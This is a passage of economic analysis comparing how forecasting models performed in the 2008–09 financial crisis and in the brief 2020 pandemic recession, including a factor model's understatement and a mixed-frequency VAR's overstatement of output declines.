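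The financial crisis built up over several quarters. Credit spreads widened in 2007, output fell steeply in the last quarter of 2008 and the first quarter of 2009, and each month's data were a useful guide to the next month. This left time for updating to improve the forecasts, though the models kept predicting too quick a return to normal. The pandemic recession lasted only two months by the NBER's dating, from February to April 2020. Activity was already rising when April's figures came out in May, so the figures were very useful for estimating the second quarter's average but misleading about the direction of the economy.

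The forecasts for later quarters therefore went wrong in opposite directions. At the end of 2008, Liebermann's factor model greatly understated the fall still to come in the next quarter, and in May 2020 the mixed-frequency VAR greatly overstated how long output would stay depressed. Forecasters could not have learned from the monthly data which mistake to guard against, because in both cases the data showed only a large fall. The causes differed, and in 2020 forecasters knew that governments had closed businesses and would at some point reopen them. The SPF panel could use that knowledge in mid-May, but the model's equations could not include it.
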